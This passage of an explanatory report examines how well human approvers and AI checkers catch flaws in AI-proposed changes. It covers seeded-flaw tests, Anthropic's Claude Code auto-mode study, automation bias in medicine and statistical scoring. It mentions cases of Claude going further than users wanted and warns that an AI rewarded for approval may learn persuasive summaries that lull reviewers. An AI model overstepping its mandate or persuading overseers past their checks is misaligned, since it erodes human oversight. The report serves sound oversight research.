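In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for either of two rare letters, T and O. The researchers added 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and measured detection only on the ordinary displays. When all the extra displays contained one letter, the students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a version with an eye tracker, people looked first at shapes similar to the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays.

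Becker and colleagues then tried leaving out the feedback on the extra displays. Across the results with and without feedback, planting one letter in 80% of the extra displays raised its detection from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which wasn't significant. The extra targets improved detection of the frequent letter even without feedback.

An approver who keeps seeing outdated lists of test problems may likewise learn to open the settings file first and spend less time on the reward. The catch rate would rise while the approver's chance of noticing a bad reward stayed the same or fell. However, letters on a screen are far simpler than training changes, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied planted targets would help people find a whole category, such as weapons.

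Testers can limit this effect by varying the types of flaws they plant. If the 10 natural flaws in 1,000 proposals are spread evenly over nine types, an approver sees each type about once. Planting 10 more flaws of a single type makes that type about ten times as common, whereas spreading them over all nine types only about doubles the frequency of each.

### The conflict with getting enough flaws

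When planted flaws are rare, a test produces very little data. At a rate of 1 per 100, an approver who reviews 20 real proposals a week would take 50 weeks to see 10 planted flaws, and 10 are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely. At a rate of 20 per 100, seeing 10 would take two and a half weeks.

Evans and colleagues dealt with this by pooling results from 14 radiologists, which gave a reliable result for the practice but not for any individual. A large company could do the same with its approvers. A small team might have to run the test for a year, or seed flaws more densely and treat the measured catch rate as probably too high.

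Some queues are too short for sparse seeding. If an approver sees only five major changes a month, adding one planted flaw and one control means that two of the seven proposals are tests. The testers could plant a flaw every few months instead, and use a separate practice session to collect more decisions.

The hospital study suggests a way to combine live and practice tests. Testers plant a set of flaws sparsely in the live queue, then give the same flaws to other approvers in a practice session where half of the proposals are flawed. If the practice group finds a flaw that the live approver missed, the evidence was visible, and the company should look at workload, attention and pressure to approve. If nobody finds it in either setting, the approvers may lack the knowledge or tools to detect it. The company should never use the practice catch rate as an estimate of the live catch rate.

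### From pictures to documents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at images, whereas approvers read text. A screener who looks straight at a gun in a bag will usually recognise it, but an approver may read the sentence that contains the flaw, understand every word and still not see why it matters. A rise in the threshold could still affect both tasks, because both end in a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty. Approvers can also stop reading early, just as screeners can stop searching early.

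Some experiments come closer to an approver's work. In a study published in 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had volunteers handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, with cyberattacks in 1%, 5% or 20% of them. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Caruso and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people matching unfamiliar faces missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback.

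Another experiment, also from 2018, suggests the opposite effect. David Levari and colleagues asked people to act as an ethics committee and decide whether to allow proposed scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people started to reject ambiguous ones that they would have allowed before. Of these tasks, this one is the closest to approval, since people accepted or rejected written proposals and got no feedback on their decisions. But they were deciding what counts as unethical, not looking for a hidden mistake.

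An approver whose queue contains few flaws could therefore become too lenient or too fussy. A falling catch rate with few rejected controls would be a sign of leniency. If the approver rejected more and more controls and the catch rate didn't improve, that would be a sign that they had started objecting to harmless things.

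## What people catch when an AI makes the proposal

Most people in the experiments so far searched for flaws without help. Someone approving AI-designed training changes starts from an AI's recommendation and often also has an AI reviewer's report. In the closest test of that situation, Anthropic planted dangerous commands among those its coding agent asked people to approve.

### One dangerous command per session

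Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer. In manual mode, it pauses before many commands and asks the user to approve or reject them. In auto mode, a second AI model checks each command instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes.

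The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic checker stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

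| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the person to the checker would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the checker's, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 allowed commands instead of 6. Commands that got past the checker were apparently harder for people to catch too.

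Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the vendor chose at random when the command appeared, the people who had reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

### Commands and plans

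In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work.

A proposed training change is more like a plan than a command. It includes reasons, takes time to read and may determine what a team does for the next week. A permission prompt shows a single command, and a developer may see dozens a day. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many bad training changes an approver would stop, and the plan figure gives some reason to expect a higher rate.

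However, 39% is the share of all plans that users rejected, not the share of flawed plans that they caught. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer another method or forgot to mention something in their request. A user could reject 39% of plans for reasons like these and still approve every plan with a serious flaw. Rejecting a plan also causes little delay, since Claude can write another in a minute or so, while rejecting a training change may hold up several people. So approvers of training changes will probably reject fewer proposals for reasons of taste.

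Developers also have chances to catch a mistake after they approve a plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, describes oversight that begins when they configure and plan the work and continues while they verify the results. It calls these practices ad hoc and still evolving. An approver who relies on later checks should know whether the company has any.

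The usage data also show how people avoid prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. A company with a long approval queue should expect its engineers to look for similar shortcuts, such as describing a training change as routine maintenance. A catch rate would not include changes that bypass approval this way, because it covers only those that reach the approver.

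### How the test's design affects the figure

With 1,053 people, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The design matters much more.

A mock environment contains nothing anyone needs, so a tester could reasonably approve a command there that they would reject on their own computer. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Both conditions probably made the catch rate lower than it would be for people guarding real work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

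The figure was higher because the commands were obviously dangerous. An outdated list of test problems looks like any other line in a settings file, so an approver as inattentive as these testers would presumably miss it even more often.

Giving each tester one dangerous command hides the differences between people, though it doesn't bias the average. Each tester may have had a one-in-seven chance of stopping the command, or one tester in seven may have been careful enough to stop every such command while the rest would have stopped none. In the second case, a company could solve much of the problem by choosing its approvers well. The dangerous prompt was also just one among dozens, and people tend to miss rare targets more often.

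The article gives no false rejection rate for the testers, so their sensitivity is uncertain. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, the share of all prompts that ordinary users reject, their sensitivity would be −1.10 + 1.88, or about 0.78. That is half the sensitivity of approver A in the first section. At that sensitivity, testers strict enough to reject 10% of safe commands would still catch only about 31% of dangerous ones. The estimate is rough because the 3% figure comes from different people doing different work.

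In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used a design that would allow a better estimate. Participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes failed those checks. The researchers recorded where people looked and what they clicked, and followed them from superficial checking to relevant evaluation, detection and repair. A company could record the same stages for its approvers to learn whether those who missed a flaw never opened the file or read it and saw nothing wrong.

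Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason for caution, since it published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default for many customers. The outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, so the main risk of bias is in the choice of commands. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which the checker is designed to block, and subtler ones might have narrowed the gap.

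Other results suggest that the checker is good but doesn't always reach 89%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version that wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

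The checker also did better in real use, though the evidence is less decisive. Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

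Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the company's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic checking is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

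Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A change to how a company trains its main model deserves at least as much care. The experiment therefore strongly supports finding out how carefully the approver reviews, but gives only weak support for replacing the approver with a checker.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

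*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses two explanations for results like these. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when available evidence contradicts them. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many requests for approval.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Their catch rate later fell from 17% to 5%. If fatigue caused that whole drop, breaks and shorter sessions could recover at most about 12 percentage points.

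The early misses aren't necessarily automation bias either. Some testers may not have understood the command, or may have thought nothing in the environment mattered. Measuring automation bias requires a comparison in which the same proposal comes from a person. A company could submit a flawed training change to some approvers as an AI's work and to others as an engineer's, provided the engineer agrees. If both groups stopped it equally often, the AI's authorship wouldn't explain their misses.

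In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to trust advice from any source that seems competent.

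Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who review an AI's work gradually get worse at reviewing it, because they stop practising the skills they need to judge it. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of automated systems lose the skills they need to take over when the automation fails. An approver who no longer designs experiments might similarly stop noticing unfair comparisons.

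Direct evidence for this is thin. Sánchez found one study, of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the share was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. Nobody assigned the AI at random, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

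A company could make the problem worse by training its AI on past approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for approval may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people accept without much thought. They offer this as an argument rather than an experimental result, but a seeded-flaw test could help check it. If the approval rate rose over a year while the catch rate fell, the proposals might have become more persuasive without becoming better. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it notices.

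### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical researchers have measured how people respond to right and wrong machine advice more carefully than anyone has for coding agents. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported an experiment with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

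| Radiologists | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the advice was right, and experience made a large difference only when it was wrong. If an AI's proposals are usually sound, an expert approver and a novice may therefore have almost identical records until they review a flawed proposal.

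We can't infer from the experiment how often radiologists follow wrong advice at work, because its AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the ratings. Radiologists might follow a larger share of the wrong advice from a more accurate AI, because people who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to doubt it.

Other research also suggests that expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many experiments, found 13 that separated correct from incorrect advice. In those experiments, experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. People also agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice.

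In one study that closely resembles a seeded-flaw test, 20 primary care physicians reviewed replies that a language model had written to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately. The catch rate was therefore 25% to 35%, close to the 30% of major errors that medical reviewers found in research papers. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of physicians sent the faulty reply unedited.

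According to Medical Economics, all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error, so the result wasn't due to a few careless physicians. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The messages were simulated, but the physicians, much like an approver with a finished proposal, only had to decide whether to change a finished draft.

Training people in AI doesn't remove the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. One group could consult ChatGPT's ordinary suggestions. The other group could consult suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted in three of the cases, and it reasoned significantly less accurately. About 70% of participants chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM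 Clinician. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to help physicians decide when to be suspicious. In it, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light that combined accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two aids separately, but the traffic light seems the more likely cause because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three cases to doubt.

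### When the machine flags nothing

An AI reviewer can mislead an approver by failing to flag a flaw as well as by giving bad advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which 10 professional mammogram readers examined 60 cases, first without AI and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas.

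In the 14 cases where the tool had failed to mark a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less closely at these images. But when the tool marked harmless areas, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases, up from 21% without it. People seem to check what a machine marks and look less carefully at the rest. The study was small, and every reader used the tool in the second round, so the order may have affected the results.

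People show this kind of reliance even when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to look for cancers in mammograms, 10% of which contained one. A red box marked the right place for 60% of the cancers and the wrong place for another 20%. The remaining 20% had no box. The students missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place and the most when there was no box.

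Kunar also tested when to show the boxes. When students could choose whether to see them, they chose to only about a third of the time. They missed more cancers overall than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). In a second experiment, students had to examine the mammogram and give an answer before the boxes appeared, and could then change their answer. They missed fewer cancers than with automatic boxes and raised no more false alarms.

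This suggests that approvers should record a first decision before they open the AI reviewer's report. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people write down their own view before they see the AI's. Kunar, citing other eye-tracking work, notes a risk that people search less thoroughly the first time because they expect the machine to catch what they miss. A company could check for this by comparing the approver's first decisions with decisions made when no AI report will follow.

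### Whether the AI's explanation helps

An approver can't easily avoid the proposing AI's opinion, since the AI argues for the change in its proposal. A good explanation could help the approver find a mistake in the AI's reasoning, but it could also make a bad idea sound convincing.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. The errors were GPT-4's own, not planted ones. When its diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong answer this often:

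| What the radiologists saw | Gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses, with reasons | 63% to 80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without GPT-4. Still, a ranked list apparently leads readers to think its first item won a fair comparison. An AI proposal that lists five possible training changes and recommends the first might have the same effect.

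Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall results, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than for radiologists working alone. So hiding all of an AI's reasoning from approvers would probably be a mistake.

Anthropic removes Claude's own messages before its automatic checker reads a session, so that Claude can't talk the checker into a bad decision. When Anthropic left in those messages and the output of Claude's tools, the checker did worse on a set of real actions that had gone too far.

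These results are compatible if an explanation helps people who can check each step and misleads those who can't. A radiologist can check a stated reason against the image, but an approver can check the AI's reasons only if the proposal links its claims to the code, data and results. Approvers could read those files before the AI's argument, though none of these studies tested that order on people approving training changes.

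### What AI reviewers catch

Approvers will increasingly rely on AI reviewers, partly because they're fast and cheap. The checker's 89% came from obviously dangerous commands, and a defective training change is usually harder to spot. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a study of AI code review, is a better guide.

Researchers asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 AI-written repairs to Django, a widely used program for building websites. All 90 had passed the original automatic tests, but the researchers' final judgement, based mainly on stricter tests, was that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The models could read the code and write and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every repair at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

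| Model | Low effort: wrong / correct repairs rejected | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 33% / 6% | 53% / 6% | 55% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 35% / 6% | 40% / 9% | 51% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 22% / 6% | 36% / 20% | 49% / 11% |

In each cell, the first figure is the catch rate and the second is the false rejection rate. Even the best setting let 45% of the wrong repairs through. If a sixth of repairs were wrong, a review by Opus at medium effort would raise the share of accepted repairs that are correct from 83% to 91%.

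For 32 of the 55 repairs counted as wrong under the stricter tests, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Some apparent misses could therefore be correct approvals. Shen works for Trust My Bot, whose product uses AI to review every code change, but the results are not favourable to AI reviewers.

Reviewing a change twice with the same model may not help much. Opus reviewed 20 of the repairs a second time at high effort and gave the same verdict on all of them. It accepted 71% of wrong repairs when its memory of the official repair seemed to influence the review, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder repairs may account for some of that difference, but an AI reviewer that recognises a training method could similarly judge the method it remembers and overlook a mistake in the code.

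A better AI reviewer doesn't necessarily make the human approver better. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, barely above the 74% scored by doctors who couldn't.

These findings affect how testers should score an approver who works with an AI reviewer. If the reviewer flagged 55% of planted flaws, and the approver stopped 90% of the flagged ones but only 20% of the others, the overall catch rate would be 58.5%. If the next AI system made subtler mistakes and the reviewer flagged only 20% of them, the same approver's catch rate would fall to 34%.

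Testers should therefore report the approver's catch rate separately for flaws that the company's usual AI reviewer flagged and flaws that it missed. They can also test a missed flaw on two groups of approvers, one with the AI's report and one without. If the group without the report catches the flaw more often, the report is making people less careful, as happened with the unmarked cancers in the mammography study.

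## How many flaws to plant and how to score the results

The same approval decisions can give very different catch rates, depending on what the testers count as a catch. They need to decide this before the test begins, because afterwards it's tempting to pick whichever definition gives the better rate.

### What counts as a catch

Suppose a company plants 40 flawed proposals and 40 controls, and its approvers respond like this:

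| First response | Flawed proposals | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, naming the planted flaw | 18 | – |
| Rejected for another reason | 4 | 4 |
| Asked for more evidence | 6 | 8 |
| Approved | 12 | 28 |

The catch rate is 45% (18 of 40) if only rejections that name the flaw count, 55% if any rejection counts, and 70% if requests for more evidence count as well.

The strict rule best measures whether the approver stopped the flaw. Suppose an approver rejects the new filter for mathematical web pages because its documentation is thin. The team will improve the documentation and resubmit the filter, with the June test problems still in the training data. Testers can still be generous about what counts as naming the flaw. For example, the answer key for that filter accepts a mention of the suspicious June scores.

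Testers still need to count rejections for any reason, because an approver can't name a planted flaw in a control. By that count, the approvers reject 55% of flawed proposals and 10% of controls, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.41. If requests for evidence also count as rejections, the figures rise to 70% and 30% and sensitivity falls to 1.05, so the approvers look worse at telling flawed proposals from sound ones even though their catch rate is higher.

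A request for evidence isn't a final decision, so the submitter should answer it and the testers should score what the approver does next. Suppose the approver reads the answers, then names the flaw and rejects the proposal in four of the six flawed cases they had asked about, but approves the other two and all eight controls. The strict catch rate is 22 of 40, or 55%, and the false rejection rate is still 10%.

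Two people should score the approvers' comments separately, without knowing who wrote them, because approvers may describe one flaw in several ways. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from reviews of software documents in which a single defect could appear in several places. Two people had to merge the reviewers' lists to avoid counting the same defect twice.

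It also helps to record why an approver missed a flaw, but testers are poor judges of this. GAO (2008) criticised the TSA's inspectors for not systematically recording why screeners failed their tests. The TSA later told its testers to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to treat a procedure as important. GAO (2019) found that testers often chose one of these causes by default, after ruling out the other two. The review software can log whether an approver opened the settings file or searched the training data, which is much easier to establish than why they missed the flaw.

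### The approver and the whole process

A planted flaw may have to get past automatic tests, the approver and a later reviewer. If the testers record where each flaw stops, one test can measure both the approver and the whole process. Here is an invented example with 80 planted flaws:

| Stage | Flaws that reach it | Flaws it stops | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | 80 | 40 | 50% |
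| Approver | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Later reviewer | 26 | 2 | 8% |
| Whole process | 80 | 56 | 70% |

The whole process stopped 70% of the planted flaws, so the other 30% would have reached a training run. The 70% would be a misleading measure of human approval, because people stopped only 16 of the 80 flaws.

The approver's 35% applies only to flaws that the automatic tests let through, which are probably harder to catch than average. If the company improves those tests, the approver may receive even harder flaws and catch a smaller share of them while being just as careful as before.

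The table can't show what would happen without the approver, because the later reviewer never saw the 14 flaws that the approver stopped. The testers could find out by passing those proposals on to the reviewer as if the approver had accepted them. Anthropic could calculate how little its testers added to the automatic checker because both had judged the same 1,053 commands.

### How uncertain a catch rate is

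An approver who catches 60% of flaws in the long run could easily catch 9 or 15 of the 20 flaws in a test. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible long-run rates. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should include the true rate.

The 95% confidence interval given in most textbooks often contains the true rate less than 95% of the time. It is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) / *n*], where *n* is the number of flaws planted. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains the true rate. For a true rate of 50%, it does so 95.1% of the time with 17 trials, but only 91.9% with 40. It does worse when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%, and a larger test doesn't reliably fix this. For a true rate of 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5%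 of the time with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592.

For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a very similar one named after Jeffreys. For larger tests, their recommended methods give much the same answer. If an approver catches *x* of *n* flaws, the 95% Wilson interval is

[*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)] / (*n* + 3.84)

| Test | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
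|---|---|---|---|
| US airport checkpoints, 2015 | 3 of 70 | 4% | 1.5% to 12% |
| Cancers planted in a hospital's screening work | 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| Dangerous commands shown to Claude Code testers | 143 of 1,053 | 14% | 12% to 16% |
| Approver A in the first section | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |

For the airport result, the textbook formula gives −0.5% to 9%, although a catch rate can't be negative.

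These intervals allow only for chance, not for weaknesses in a test's design.

The number of flaws to plant depends on what the company wants to find out. Twenty are enough to tell a poor approver from a good one, since catching 6 of 20 gives an interval of 15% to 52% and catching 16 gives 58% to 92%. Twenty aren't enough to show whether training has raised a catch rate from 60% to 70%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many flaws.

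| Flaws planted | 95% interval if the approver catches half | Lower bound if the approver catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 74% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 86% |
| 40 | 35% to 65% | 93% |
| 60 | 38% to 62% | 95% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 97% |

The testers should fix the number of planted flaws in advance. If they keep planting flaws until the catch rate looks respectable, they will overstate it. The TSA had a safeguard against this when it compared local testers with headquarters testers. Local teams could run a scenario as often as they liked, but GAO reports that only the first four tests counted towards the comparison.

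### What a perfect score proves

The last column of the table is based on the chance of catching all *n* flaws, which is *C*ⁿ if the approver's true catch rate is *C* and each flaw is an independent trial. An approver with a true rate of 80% would catch 10 out of 10 about 11% of the time, so a perfect score on 10 flaws doesn't rule out 80%.

The 95% lower bound is the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance. Setting *C*ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

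lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an approver catches all 10 of 10 planted flaws, we can be 95% confident that their catch rate is at least 74%. At the same confidence level, showing a catch rate of at least 95% requires catching 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93 with one miss. Showing at least 99% requires 299 out of 299.

If an organisation approves about 200 major changes a year and plants one flaw for every 20 real proposals, it plants 10 flaws a year. Catching all 10 shows only that its catch rate is probably above 74%. Planting 59 would take about six years.

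An organisation of this size could plant all 59 flaws in one year with 59 controls, but then 118 of about 318 proposals, or 37%, would be tests. Flaws would be so common that the approvers would probably catch a larger share of them than usual. The organisation therefore can't show in a single year that its approvers normally catch 95% of flaws. It can find out whether they catch very few. Missing three or more out of 10 would also be strong evidence against a 95% catch rate, because the chance of that would be only about 1% if the true rate were 95%.

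### Several flaws for the same approver

The intervals above treat every planted flaw as a separate piece of evidence. When one approver receives 10 of them, the results tend to resemble one another, because a careful person catches most and a careless one misses most. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of the result:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

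Here *m* is the number of flaws each approver receives, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one approver's results are to each other. If ρ is 0, two results from the same approver are no more alike than results from different approvers. If ρ is 1, each approver catches either all of their flaws or none.

Suppose six approvers receive 10 flaws each and ρ is 0.2. If the average catch rate is 60%, individual approvers' rates would typically range from about 40% to 80%. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 60 flaws carry as much information as about 21 independent ones (60 / 2.8). If the approvers catch 36 of the 60, the design effect widens the interval from 47%–71% to about 39%–78%.

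Giving each approver more flaws doesn't help much when there are few approvers. With six approvers and a ρ of 0.2, the results are equivalent to at most 30 independent flaws (6 / 0.2), however many each approver reviews. Giving two flaws each to 30 approvers would be equivalent to 50. Anthropic avoided the problem by showing each of its testers a single dangerous command.

Six approvers are too few to estimate ρ well, so the testers should try several values. The 60 flaws provide about as much information as 32 independent flaws if ρ is 0.1, and about as much as 13 if ρ is 0.4.

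The correction matters if the company wants to draw conclusions about approvers in general, including people it hasn't hired yet. If it employs only these six and wants to know only about them, it can leave the correction out, because all six took the test and the differences between them aren't sampling error. It should still look at each person's results.

Results can cluster by flaw too. If the testers give the same outdated list to 10 approvers, they learn little about any other flaw. The same formula applies, with *m* as the number of approvers who receive each flaw.

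### How many controls to plant

Controls need as much care as flaws, because the false rejection rate is as uncertain as the catch rate. In the example, if reviewers reject four of the 40 controls, the false rejection rate is 10%, with an interval of 4% to 23%.

Sensitivity is calculated from both rates, so it is affected by the uncertainty in each. Approver A rejected 12 of 20 flawed proposals and 2 of 20 controls, for a sensitivity of 1.53. The 95% interval is about 0.6 to 2.5, so Approver A could be barely able to tell flawed proposals from sound ones or very good at it. Using roughly equal numbers of flawed proposals and controls is a sensible default.

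If an approver rejects no controls, the formula for sensitivity gives no finite value, because z(0%) is infinite. A common fix is to add half to the number of rejections and one to the number of proposals. Zero of 20 then becomes 0.5 of 21, or about 2.4%.

Approvers will sometimes be right to reject a control, so someone who doesn't know who the approver is should judge each objection. If the objection holds, the testers should take that proposal out of the controls and count the flaw as a natural one that the approver caught.

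### Estimating how many natural flaws got through

Planted flaws can also help to estimate how many natural ones the approver missed. This was the original purpose of Harlan Mills's error seeding. If approvers find planted and natural flaws equally easily, they should find the same share of each:

planted found / planted = natural found / natural flaws

Rearranging this gives Mills's estimate:

natural flaws = natural found × planted / planted found

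Suppose the testers plant 20 flaws, and the approver catches 12 of them and also stops 6 proposals with natural flaws. The estimated total is 6 × 20 / 12, or 10 natural flaws, so the approver would have missed 4. Experts have to confirm the 6 first, because counting a sound proposal that the approver rejected as flawed would inflate the estimate.

Small changes in the counts can change the estimate a lot. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, gives the example of a tester who finds 25 errors in a program with 80 natural errors and 20 planted ones. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate is exactly right. If 4 are planted, it rises to 105 natural errors, and if 6 are, it falls to 63. In the approver's case, the interval for 12 of 20 is 39% to 78%, so the 6 natural flaws found could imply a total of anywhere from about 8 to about 15. Even that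 range doesn't account for chance in how many natural flaws the approver found. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) showed how to calculate proper confidence limits for Mills's method.

The assumption that planted and natural flaws are equally hard to catch is a bigger problem. If the approver catches 60% of planted flaws but only 30% of natural ones, and catches 6 natural flaws, then there were 20 natural flaws and the approver missed 14.

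| Approver's true catch rate for natural flaws | Natural flaws | Natural flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as Mills's method assumes | 10 | 4 |
| 40% | 15 | 9 |
| 30% | 20 | 14 |
| 20% | 30 | 24 |

All four rows would produce the same test result, so the company couldn't tell from the test that its estimate was wrong. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 objection by John Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Andrews found signs that faults planted by hand are harder to find than natural ones. A company therefore can't assume that its estimate is off in a particular direction.

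Sorting flaws by difficulty helps somewhat, and the Air Force report includes models that do this. Suppose the approver caught 9 of 10 easy planted flaws and 3 of 10 hard ones. If 3 of the 6 natural flaws the approver found were easy and 3 were hard, the estimated totals are 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3 easy flaws, and 3 × 10 / 3, or 10 hard ones. That makes about 13 natural flaws, of which the approver missed about 7, compared with 10 and 4 without sorting. The method works only if someone can grade the natural flaws on the same scale, and it can't account for a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

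### Using two reviewers instead of planted flaws

Capture-recapture avoids the need for realistic planted flaws. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many have marks. If most do, the population is probably small.

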